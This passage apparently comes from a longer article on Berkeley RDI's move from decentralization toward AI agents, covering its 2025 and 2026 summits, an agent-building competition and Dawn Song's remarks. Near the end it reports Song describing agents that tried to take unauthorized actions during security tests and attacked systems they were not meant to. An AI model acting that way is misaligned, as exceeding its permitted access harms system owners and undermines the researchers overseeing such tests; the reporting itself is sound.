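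RDI moved the subject to a separate event. On August 3, 2025, it held a summit in Berkeley to bring researchers and companies together on "responsible innovation in decentralization and AI" (Berkeley RDI, *Summit on Decentralization & AI 2025*, 2025). The center expected a very successful year. Its 2024 summit in New York had drawn over 500 people, about half as many as the one in 2023.

The day before, also in Berkeley, the center held its first Agentic AI Summit. In *Agentic AI Summit 8/2 UC Berkeley*, rdi_berkeley (2025) advertised the summit as building on the MOOC. Matei Zaharia, the listed co-instructor of the Fall 2023 class, was a featured speaker. More than 2,000 people attended in person, and over 40,000 watched online. RDI had combined decentralization and AI in one program in 2023, but two years later it held a separate one-day event for each.

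In 2026 the agents summit ran for both days of the first weekend in August. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Summit 2026* (2026) lists themes ranging from coding and robotics to finance and AI safety, but not decentralization. The center's start-up program, once the Berkeley Blockchain Xcelerator, had also dropped "Blockchain" from its name by February 2026, when RDI was inviting agent start-ups to apply, according to that month's *Agentic AI Weekly* (Berkeley RDI, 2026).

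Agents had replaced decentralization as the main subject of the center's teaching and its largest public events. The center kept decentralization in its name and ran the 2026 summit with the Responsible Decentralized Intelligence Foundation. It may still do a good deal of research on decentralization.

### RDI in 2026

No RDI course from 2026 has turned up, but there may have been one, because the center's newsletters don't list all of its teaching. That spring, the newsletters mostly covered AgentX–AgentBeats, a competition in which people built agents and tests for agents. More than 1,300 teams had joined by February, and the judges included people who had made widely used benchmarks. The center also advertised a research workshop on the safety and security of agents "in the wild", meaning in real use.

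About 5,000 people attended the August summit, according to the August 12 issue of Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026). Song argued there that making models better at coding unavoidably makes them better at hacking. This is a problem for a course on building agents, because much of what helps students write better coding agents would also help an attacker.

The newsletter also quotes Song on agents that tried to take unauthorized actions during security tests. She said the test environment can itself become a target. Researchers can only test whether an agent can break into computers by giving it one to attack, and a capable agent may attack one it wasn't meant to.

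By then Song had taken a second job as vice president of AI research at Meta Superintelligence Labs. The same newsletter reported that Meta had released a small model for agents, which people can download and run on their own machines. That is closer to what Song described in 2022 than an agent on a company's servers, though Meta still decides which models to release. So working for Meta doesn't show that Song has given up on the idea that people should control their own agents.
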